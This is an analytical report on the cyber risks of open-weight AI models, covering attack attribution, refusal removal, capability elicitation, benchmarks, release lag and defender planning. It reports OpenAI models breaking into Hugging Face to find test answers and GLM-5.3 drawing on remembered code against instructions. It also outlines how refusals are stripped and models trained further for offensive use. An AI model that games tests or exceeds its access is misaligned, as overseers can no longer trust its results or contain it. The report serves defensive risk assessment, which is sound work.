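| Search for flaws in routers | Jailbreak, probably of a hosted model | Shows the false cover story | Attackers not named | Google |
| Coral Sleet's malware | Jailbreak, probably of a hosted model | Model not named | Microsoft tracks the group | VPNCentral |
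| Resale of access to premium models | Stolen or fake accounts | Strong for the trade as a whole | Most buyers unknown | Google Threat Intelligence Group; traeai |
| 52 web applications without safeguards | Paid or free service built on an open-weight model | Researchers traced the models | Users unknown, many not criminals | Lin and colleagues |
| Campaign in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan | Claude Code with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which may or may not have been self-run | Names both models | High confidence in suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators | Deepwatch |
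| ConnectWise and other break-ins | Unknown, through ARTEX | Identifies only the agent software | Microsoft blames Storm-0940 | Greig |
| South Korean banks | Unknown, through ARTEX | Identifies only the agent software | Attackers not named | IntelFusions |
| JadePuffer ransomware | Unknown | Model not named | Attackers not named | Ankura |
| False job applicants | Unknown | Model not named | CrowdStrike blames a North Korean group | HSToday |
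| Intrusion at Hugging Face | OpenAI's own models in a test | OpenAI confirmed it | No criminal involved | ThreatDown |
| Model swap at Prime Intellect | Safeguard-free open-weight model on the victim's servers | Company tested the substitute | Intruder unknown | Prime Intellect |

The intruder at Prime Intellect had a safeguard-free model, but left it on the victim's servers for customers to use, and nothing suggests that the model helped with the break-in. No case in the table shows an attacker using a privately run, safeguard-free model to break into anything.

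### Lambert's argument about GLM-5.3

On 6 October 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that the worst fears about open-weight models had not come true. He quotes this argument in a later post, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, some commentators warned of disaster if criminals obtained it. Lambert held that GLM-5.3 had now reached the same level and had been downloadable for over a month with little public sign of change. He concluded that even an accidental release of Mythos's weights would have sped up existing cybercrime without causing a sudden jump in risk. Blanco (2026), discussing the argument on the blog of the hosting company Donweb, stated more narrowly that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

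This is good evidence against a prediction of immediate catastrophe. If GLM-5.3 had let criminals shut down hospitals or power grids worldwide, the public would have noticed, even if investigators couldn't identify the model.

It is much weaker evidence that attackers weren't using GLM-5.3, because Z.ai had published the weights only six weeks earlier and investigations often take longer than that. Storm-0940's campaign, for example, had been running since September, but Microsoft did not describe its use of AI agents until 21 October. So when Lambert wrote that little had changed, at least one serious AI-assisted campaign was under way that he could not have counted. Nobody has shown that this campaign used GLM-5.3, but attacks that did could have gone unreported for just as long.

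Anthropic's claim was also more modest than the one Lambert attacked. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, which can be true before anyone has carried out an attack. They added that defenders could benefit too.

Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October, after a wave of security emergencies. He largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He had written that the world would have been "fine", and now thought the word understated the trouble for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting disaster. One of his examples was an experiment by Epoch AI, a research group, which used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computers of people who visited it in Firefox. Lambert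 pointed out that a criminal would still have to get victims to the site. The experiment shows that GLM-5.3 can do serious work for an attacker, though the people using it here were researchers.

### "Black October"

Most of the emergencies that prompted Lambert's second post came on 21 and 22 October 2026, and people soon called them "Black October". Le Fil IA lists critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, and in GitLab, a service where programmers store code. It also lists a poisoned software package that stole passwords, and a hosting company that closed after intruders compromised 321,810 accounts. The ConnectWise break-in was grouped with these emergencies because Microsoft published its findings that week.

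The most alarming item was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in, which defenders found using hosted models. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google-owned Wiz independently found the flaws some weeks later with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Calif said it used only generally available models and that its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model.

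If open-weight models played a part, it was more likely in the attacks that followed. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) describes how news of the flaws leaked before PHP's maintainers could publish the fix. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for letting out a video of the exploit, and another company for publishing its own fixes six hours early. Attackers were exploiting the flaws before the official patch arrived. Silcock, a software developer who claims no expertise in security, writes that people now use AI models to work backwards very quickly from any announced patch to an exploit. GLM-5.3 could probably help with this, but nobody has shown that attackers used it on PHP2Shell.

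The same gap appears in the best-documented damage. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that hackers linked to China used the flaws against targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. The reporting does not establish whether they used AI. ConnectWise's attackers did use AI agents, but Microsoft's published findings do not identify the model. In another incident, a researcher said that Claude, also a hosted model, had broken the weak keys of an Indian company that vouches for websites' identities, after a single request.

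There is therefore no proof that an open-weight model had any part in Black October, and every model anyone has named is hosted. The week is also a poor measure of how much attacks had increased. Le Fil IA reports an estimate by the AI researcher Joshua Achiam that only 4 of about 16 major incidents happened that week. The rest were older discoveries that happened to come out at the same time. The monthly number of newly catalogued software flaws had reportedly risen from about 4,000 in April to 15,000, but much of that increase may come from defenders checking their own code.

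### Why private use rarely appears in the record

Providers of hosted models can publish what their logs show about attackers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, could classify a year of real attacks because Anthropic had investigated them. When an attacker runs a model privately, no provider has such records. The victim's own logs show failed logins, commands and stolen files, but these look much the same whichever model the attacker used. Investigators usually identify the model only if they seize a computer, find an exposed server or get information from someone inside the group.

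This difference can badly distort the record. Suppose attackers run 100 operations with hosted models and 100 with private copies. If providers detect and report 30% of the first group, while investigators identify the model in only 2% of the second, the public will hear of 30 hosted cases and 2 private ones. Readers could conclude that attackers prefer hosted models by fifteen to one, when they use both equally. These percentages are invented because nobody knows the real ones, but the true gap could be as wide.

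Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on hosted models, where specialist teams watch for and block them. Open-weight models, which attackers can retrain, are only a few months behind hosted ones. If Saxe is right, the most careful attackers have already moved to private copies, and the published cases overrepresent careless ones. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, similarly warns that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

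The trade in stolen and disguised accounts is evidence against this view. Criminals would have little reason to pay for access to Claude or GPT if a free private copy served them just as well. Some evidently think the hosted models are worth the risk, perhaps because they are more capable or because running a large model is inconvenient. But much of this evidence predates GLM-5.3, and attackers' preferences may have changed since. The Deepwatch case suggests that attackers may not have to choose, since a group can use a hosted model for one part of an operation and an open-weight model for another.

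### How far missing evidence should lower an estimate

The lack of a proven case should lower a planner's estimate of how many attackers use safeguard-free models, but not their estimate of what those models can do. The size of the reduction depends on how likely investigators are to identify such a model when attackers use one. If each attack independently has a chance *p* of leading to a public identification, the chance of no public identifications after *n* attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

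Suppose a planner begins 80% sure that attackers have used privately run, safeguard-free models in ten serious attacks, and otherwise thinks there have been none. If each attack had a 5% chance of being identified, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten would be. The absence of identified cases should therefore lower the planner's confidence only to about 71%. If the claim were instead that there had been 100 such attacks, the chance that none would be identified is 0.6%, and confidence should fall to about 2%. The 5% is a guess, and a lower figure would make the absence of identified cases even weaker evidence. The public record is therefore reasonable evidence against a large number of such attacks but poor evidence against a few.

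A hospital deciding whether to fix its remote-access server doesn't need to know which model an attacker will use. It can estimate how often AI-assisted attacks happen from all the reported cases, including the campaign against Argentine healthcare organisations, and assume that any attack might involve a safeguard-free model. If it needs a separate figure for private models, perhaps to justify spending on a particular threat, it should use a wide range and record when it last checked the evidence. A model file recovered from an attacker's computer would justify raising the estimate at once. Another month without such a discovery would justify lowering it only slightly, unless investigators had also become better at identifying the models that attackers run.

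## Measuring what an attacker could make of a released model

A planner who assumes that the attacker's model will refuse nothing still has to work out what the model can do, and developers' safety tests often don't measure that. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) noted in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had been estimating the harm from open-weight releases by counting refusals, which measures only how the released version behaves. Shortly before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues, who worked there, tried to measure what a determined attacker could turn the model into. Newer models now score higher, but the method is still a useful template.

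### Why refusal rates mislead

One of OpenAI's biology tests asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its ability. Human experts scored about 20%, and the model beat them after OpenAI removed the refusals and trained it further in biology.

In the cybersecurity tests, by contrast, gpt-oss never refused a task, so its refusal rate would have made it look dangerous, yet it struggled with everything beyond the easier puzzles. A refusal rate measures how often a model declines tasks, and in these two fields it gave the wrong impression of what the model could do.

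### How to measure capability

The alternative is to match the attacker's elicitation and then test the result. The work has six steps.

1. Testers first decide how skilled and how rich the attacker is, because every later choice depends on it. A planner who worries about both a lone criminal and a state agency needs two results.

2. They remove the model's refusals. They then check that it complies with harmful requests and that it still does as well as before on ordinary tests.

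3. They give the model the tools and information that the attacker would have. CyberGym, the benchmark built on known software flaws, shows how much information matters. noze reports that one older model succeeded 3.45% of the time when it knew least about the flaw and 17.12% when it knew most. Better agent software helps too. Iozzo, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, found that it closed most of the gap between open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude Opus on the harder bug-finding tasks.

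4. They train the model further, as far as the budget allows, and let it attempt each task many times. They record how often a single attempt succeeds and how many tasks the model solves at least once.

5. They take the final score from tasks that they kept out of the training. Otherwise the model may simply remember the answers.

6. They run existing models through the same tests. The difference gives an idea of the new model's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what attackers could already do with existing tools.

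Few organisations outside AI companies, government institutes and specialist security firms can do all this. A hospital will have to use published results, but it can check which of the six steps the testers took and adjust the figure for the ones they left out.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good systems for training models, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not have built gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods, which few real attackers could match. They started from a nearly finished copy of the larger gpt-oss model, reduced its refusals to almost zero, and then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity.

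They compared the results with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, so a version of gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would support the case for release. They also tested three open-weight models that attackers could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

Training helped most in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at using a web browser. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

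For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. The extra training raised the model's score on these slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and the model stayed below o3. The researchers also used five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty, which are simulated networks for safely testing multi-step attacks. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the ranges unless the researchers gave it hints.

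Most of the failures happened because the model waited too long for slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints or gave up on promising approaches, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, so the researchers were not surprised that a few hundred more puzzles made little difference. Three other ways of improving the model's performance each added at most four percentage points.

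Wallace and colleagues also estimated what an attacker could gain by trying again. Their formula for the share of tasks that a model solves within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α), where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and α measures how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are fully independent. If it is lower, a model that has failed once is likely to fail again in the same way. A model that succeeds on 20% of first attempts would solve 75% of the tasks within 7 attempts if α were 1, but would need 39 if α were 0.5. They fitted the formula to their own results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges.

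An attacker searching a copy of some open-source code for flaws can make 367 attempts in private. The researchers point out that needing that many attempts on a live system would probably deter anyone who wanted to stay hidden. Planners should therefore assume that an attacker can make many attempts where the defender can't see them, and far fewer where the defender can.

The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but the study's comparison with three rival open-weight models made gpt-oss look more dangerous. The researchers had retrained gpt-oss to be as harmful as they could make it, but they did not retrain the rivals, as an attacker could have done.

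Better testing can't fix one weakness of comparing a model with existing ones. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say its own model adds little, while the total danger keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking at absolute risk as well. Absolute risk matters more to a defender, because a hospital, for example, has to withstand whatever attackers can do, whichever release made it possible.

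### An attacker with much less money

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues took the opposite approach to the budget in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). They allowed their attacker eight hours on a single H100, a data-centre GPU, which would cost $16 at the $2 an hour that Anthropic assumed for GLM-5.3. The attacker got no help from people or stronger models. Within that limit, the researchers tried several ways to improve the model's performance, including repeated attempts, longer attempts, better instructions and training the model on its own successes. The best results on a set of capture-the-flag challenges were more than 40% above the starting point in relative terms, so a model that initially solved 50% of the tasks would end up solving more than 70%.

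Wei and colleagues achieved more with $16 than OpenAI did with a budget of over a million dollars, probably because they used an older model on fairly easy challenges, where a lot of ability was still untapped. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss heavily before its study began, and the professional challenges were much harder. An attacker can add more when the developer has left more undone, so neither study gives a percentage that a planner can apply to every model.

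Wei and colleagues show that testing a model as released can underestimate what even an attacker with almost no money could do with it. They also distinguish between targets that stay the same after a failed attempt and targets that change, for example because an account locks. Cheap improvements to the model's performance work best when the attacker can fail without consequences.

### How much training added to GLM-5.3

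Z.ai has since provided a much larger example of what further training can do. According to noze, the company built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same base model and credited all of the improvement to post-training. A base model is the result of the long first stage of training on text, and post-training is all the training that follows. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 59 days after it released GLM-5.2.

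ExploitGym is a set of 869 tasks that require working exploits. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 solved 29 of them within two hours per task and GLM-5.3 solved 105. Outside testers also found large gains. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GLM-5.2 failed every scenario in CyScenarioBench, the company's test of long attacks. It often got through the first stages but no further. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

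An earlier pair of Z.ai models shows the same pattern. Iozzo notes that GLM-5.1 has the same base model as GLM-5, and on CyberGym's public leaderboard GLM-5 scored 43.2% and GLM-5.1 scored 68.7%.

Z.ai's training was much broader than OpenAI's, which may explain why it achieved these gains when OpenAI failed to improve gpt-oss. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company expanded its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and that GLM-5.3 also improved by 50% on Z.ai's internal coding test. Axios adds that the practice included cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai was therefore improving the general skills whose weakness had limited gpt-oss, as well as teaching the model about security.

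Few attackers have Z.ai's staff, data and computers, so a criminal gang is unlikely to repeat this, but a government might. Anyone with comparable resources who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could in principle have made similar gains in private, and the same is now true of GLM-5.3. A planner defending against such an attacker should treat the published scores as a starting point.

### What current models achieve

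Anthropic tested whether GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview could write complete exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. On a set of 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic interprets this as crossing a threshold. The percentages are small, but Irregular's results support that interpretation.

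Anthropic also had a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a popular browser, running on the researcher's own machine. This took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Epoch AI's Firefox experiment used flaws that the browser's developers had fixed in the public code but not yet in the version sent to users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The experiment is closer to real crime than most benchmarks are, because the target was a current product and an attacker would have had reason to act before users received the fixes.

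These results cover exploit writing, which is only part of an intrusion. An attacker who gets into a network must also find useful machines, steal passwords and move around. Irregular's 13 scenarios test this, and GLM-5.3 completed three. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In the three scenarios it completed, GLM-5.3 used one compromised application to reach internal services and then coordinated its work across several machines. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular used the officially released weights and that the model refused nothing.

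The best public range results for an open-weight model are for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable hosted models finished it six and seven times out of ten. In OpenAI's study a year earlier, no model had completed even an easy range without hints.

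One success in ten attempts is a rough measurement, because the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. If the true rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts on one network might raise an alarm, but a criminal can avoid that by making one attempt on each of ten poorly defended networks.

| Test | What the figure counts | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Hosted models | Source |
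|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 exploits, Anthropic's run | Attempts that produced a complete exploit | – | – | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) | Vonk |
| V8 exploits, government run | Attempts that ended in full control | – | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41, average of the most capable | UK AISI and CAISI |
| 100 open-source tasks | Full control of the program | 0% | – | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) | Vonk |
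| ExploitGym, two hours | Tasks solved, of 869 | 29 | – | 105 | 216 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | noze, from Z.ai's figures |
| CyScenarioBench | Scenarios completed at least once | 0 | – | 3 of 13 | – | Irregular; Pogorelec |
| The Last Ones | Average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | – | 28.5, average of the most capable | UK AISI and CAISI |

The first two rows use the same 41 flaws but can't be compared directly, because the testers may have used different agent software and limits. Still, they suggest that a model could match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, and trail the best hosted models. Results from ExploitGym also support this. With six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks and Mythos 5 solved 247, according to eWeek.

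### Why ExploitBench gives both 54.4% and 12%

The V8 flaws in those first two rows come from ExploitBench, a benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Published results for GLM-5.3 on this benchmark differ widely. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, give Z.ai's own score of 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Anthropic recorded 50 successes in 410 attempts, or about 12%.

The main reason is that ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. It divides the work of exploiting a flaw into 16 stages, from making the program crash to running the attacker's own code, and a model earns points for the stages it reaches. Kimi K3, for example, scored 32% without completing a single exploit. Anthropic's 12% counts only complete exploits.

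*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains why the last stages matter so much. The researchers' main concern about Mythos Preview was that it could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine those blocks into a complete attack. An attacker whose model produces only the blocks still needs a person who can combine them.

The figure to use therefore depends on the attacker. The 12% is the better guide for someone with little skill, who can only use an exploit that already works. A skilled attacker can finish what the model started, so the higher score is also relevant, though it does not measure their chance of success.

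The 12% is the share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of flaws that GLM-5.3 could exploit. If Anthropic made ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws, the 50 successes could mean that GLM-5.3 succeeded every time on five flaws and never on the others, or that it succeeded at least once on all 41. The second result would be much more useful to an attacker who can keep trying, and the total doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

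### How tests give the wrong answer

Tests underestimate what an attacker could do when the testers put in less effort than an attacker would. None of the GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tests in the table followed all six steps. Irregular used GLM-5.3 as released, and UK AISI and CAISI could run only a selection of tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot was hosting it at the time. Neither model's safeguards stopped it from attempting the attacks, so refusals did not lower the results. But nobody reports training the models further for these tests, as an attacker could. Wallace and colleagues list similar gaps in their own work. Their training data contained no real, previously unknown flaws, and their agent software was basic.

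Cheating makes scores too high. Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original file can spot the change, which is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. Cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this, and the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to.

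OpenAI had tried to prevent a related kind of cheating by blocking every website it could find that contained solutions to its challenges, and saw no cheating through the browser. Later OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a hacking test. ExploitBench has a milder version of the problem, in which models find a different way through than the flaw the task is about. noze reports that only 36.4% to 83.1% of the stages reached involved the intended flaw, depending on the model.

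A test result is still useful to defenders when the model breaks into a system in a way the testers didn't expect, because a criminal could use the same method. But if the model succeeded by remembering the answer, it may not have that advantage against a hospital's private software. Testers should read the records of successful runs and report these cases separately.

Some tests are also easier than their names suggest. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where the task is to trigger a known flaw and make the program fail in a way that a checking tool can detect, so the score doesn't show near mastery of hacking. In a separate search for new flaws, the benchmark's creators collected 759 crashes, of which only 9 were confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities.

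Cyber ranges tend to overstate what an attacker could do with a model because they make the attack too easy, whereas tests without elicitation tend to understate it. The Last Ones, for example, has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alerts. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers built in a route that works. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable companies. Nobody has measured the size of either error, so a planner can't assume that the two cancel out.

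### What the EU expects of developers

The European Union addresses elicitation in its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

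Developers that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. They must minimise the risk that a test understates what the model can do, including the risk that the model deliberately performs badly. When the danger is misuse, they must at least match the elicitation that misusers could realistically carry out. The code mentions fine-tuning, agent software, tools and extra computing during the test as ways to do this.

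For an open-weight model, complying with the code should mean testing a version that has had its refusals removed and been trained further, because a realistic attacker can produce one. But the code doesn't specify the attacker's budget or number of attempts, so two developers could assume very different attackers and both claim to comply. It also doesn't make developers outside the code publish such tests. Defenders still need to check which attacker was assumed in each report, and a report that doesn't describe one is hard to use.

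### Choosing a figure

The hospital may want to know whether an attacker who has already taken over one office computer could use a model to reach its patient records. The Last Ones is the closest published test. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which gives a low estimate of 10%. The hospital also needs a high estimate, because GLM-5.3 is better than Kimi K3 at writing exploits and an attacker can improve either model. It can use the best hosted models' success rate of seven in ten, particularly because AISI found that recent open-weight models were only four to seven months behind hosted ones.

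Even a range as wide as 10% to 70% may be enough for the decision. If one stolen password on an office computer would give access to the records, the hospital should fix that whether the figure is 10% or 70%. If a proposed defence is worth its price only when the attacker succeeds more than half the time, the hospital needs better evidence before buying it. The most useful evidence would come from a test on a copy of its own network with its own monitoring switched on, because the public ranges leave that out.

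## Estimating when closed-model abilities become downloadable

The hospital can also use the four-to-seven-month gap behind its high estimate to decide when to start work. This gap, called release lag, is the time from when a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) shows an ability to when an open-weight model matches it. Defenders can use that time to prepare.

### How AISI measured the lag

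In July 2026 AISI made its first public estimate of the lag in cyber skills, using short tasks and long attack simulations. The 70 short tasks cover skills such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security knowledge, and the hardest eight require ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

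In the simulations, each model made ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The four-to-seven-month range therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was more than seven months.

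AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. The difference matters to planners because better agent software might fix the second problem without anyone releasing a new model.

Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months. That estimate comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't check how much of the narrowing in the gap is real and how much comes from the choice of models.

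Other measurements show that the lag depends on the skill. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to Opus 4.6, but rated its overall abilities equal to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. *The hidden implications of Claude Mythos* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the lag is about three months for general ability, and calls it a bit generous to open-weight models. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, which would mean almost no lag. A planner should use a lag measured on the skill the defence is meant to counter.

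### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 140 days later, on 25 August. That gap of a little over four and a half months is near the short end of AISI's range.

Anthropic's tests found only small differences between the two models at writing exploits. They are harder to compare on long attacks, because there seems to be no public result for GLM-5.3 on either of two ranges that Mythos Preview has completed. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's finding that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Kimi K3, whose weights were due by 27 July, has completed The Last Ones once. If one success counts as a match, open-weight models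 caught up on that range in under four months. If a match means succeeding as often, they had not caught up by then.

Baptista and Chen report that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 also scored slightly higher than the newer Mythos 5 on CyberGym but lower on ExploitBench. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 in June, so when GLM-5.3's weights came out, the model was less than three months behind the best closed models at confirming known flaws and further behind at exploiting them.

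Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 arrived 12 weeks later. The forecast may still prove right, since it was about many companies and GLM-5.3 came from only one, but a defender who took six months as the earliest possible date would have been unprepared.

### Calculating the latest start

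The rule for setting a date is:

latest start = closed model's release date + lag − time needed to deploy the defence

AISI measured from one release date to another, so the planner should do the same. Deployment time has to include approval, purchasing and testing, and it ends when the defence works.

Suppose a developer releases a closed model on 9 November 2026, and the hospital wants to separate its patient records from the rest of its network, which will take six months.

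| Lag | Source of the estimate | Open-weight match expected | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | AISI, July 2026, short end | 9 March 2027 | 9 September 2026 |
| 7 months | AISI, July 2026, long end | 9 June 2027 | 9 December 2026 |
| 6 months | AISI, most of 2025, short end | 9 May 2027 | 9 November 2026 |
| 10 months | AISI, most of 2025, long end | 9 September 2027 | 9 March 2027 |

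If the lag is four months, the hospital should have started two months before the model came out. If it starts on 9 December instead, it will finish on 9 June 2027, leaving the records exposed for three months in which attackers could have the ability. If the lag is seven months, it will finish just in time.

If a defence takes longer to deploy than the lag between a closed model's release and a downloadable equivalent, work on it has to start before that release to finish in time. Slow projects therefore have to begin on a forecast, without waiting for a worrying announcement. The hospital can use the time after an announcement for work that takes days or weeks, such as closing unneeded remote access.

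The hospital doesn't have to plan for the shortest lag if starting early is expensive. Suppose a month of exposure costs *b* and a month of having the defence early costs *a*. The expected cost is lowest when the chance that the open-weight match comes before the defence is ready equals *a*/(*a* + *b*). If a month of exposure costs five times as much as a month of being early, that chance should be one in six. If the lag is equally likely to fall anywhere between four and ten months, the hospital should start on 9 October 2026 and finish on 9 April 2027, five months after the closed model's release. The costs and the even spread are invented, but anyone who would lose more by being late than by being early should aim to finish before the middle of the range.

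### How defenders used the interval

A developer can help defenders by giving them a new model before releasing it to the public, or instead of doing so. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) named partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation at launch, and about 50 organisations soon had access. They could look for flaws in their own software with a model that attackers did not have.

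Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives the company's later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July. That total comes from a survey of some of the partners and doesn't show how many of the flaws they have fixed.

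Fixing flaws has gone much more slowly, at least where outsiders can see it. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and reports flaws to the people who maintain it. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities and knew of patches for 629, or 12%, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

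Critics consider this a poor result for the effort. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, and notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used file-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

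VulnCheck's comparison is too harsh. Its figure of 217 covers only findings that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the dashboard counts all the patches Anthropic knows about. Most of the 37,966 were candidates that Anthropic had not yet sent to anyone, so maintainers had no chance to fix them. Cornelißen (2026), comparing the two sets of figures in *Glasswing*, accepts part of the criticism but notes that the public count omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products. Even so, 12% is low, and an attacker with an open-weight model could still find the unpatched flaws.

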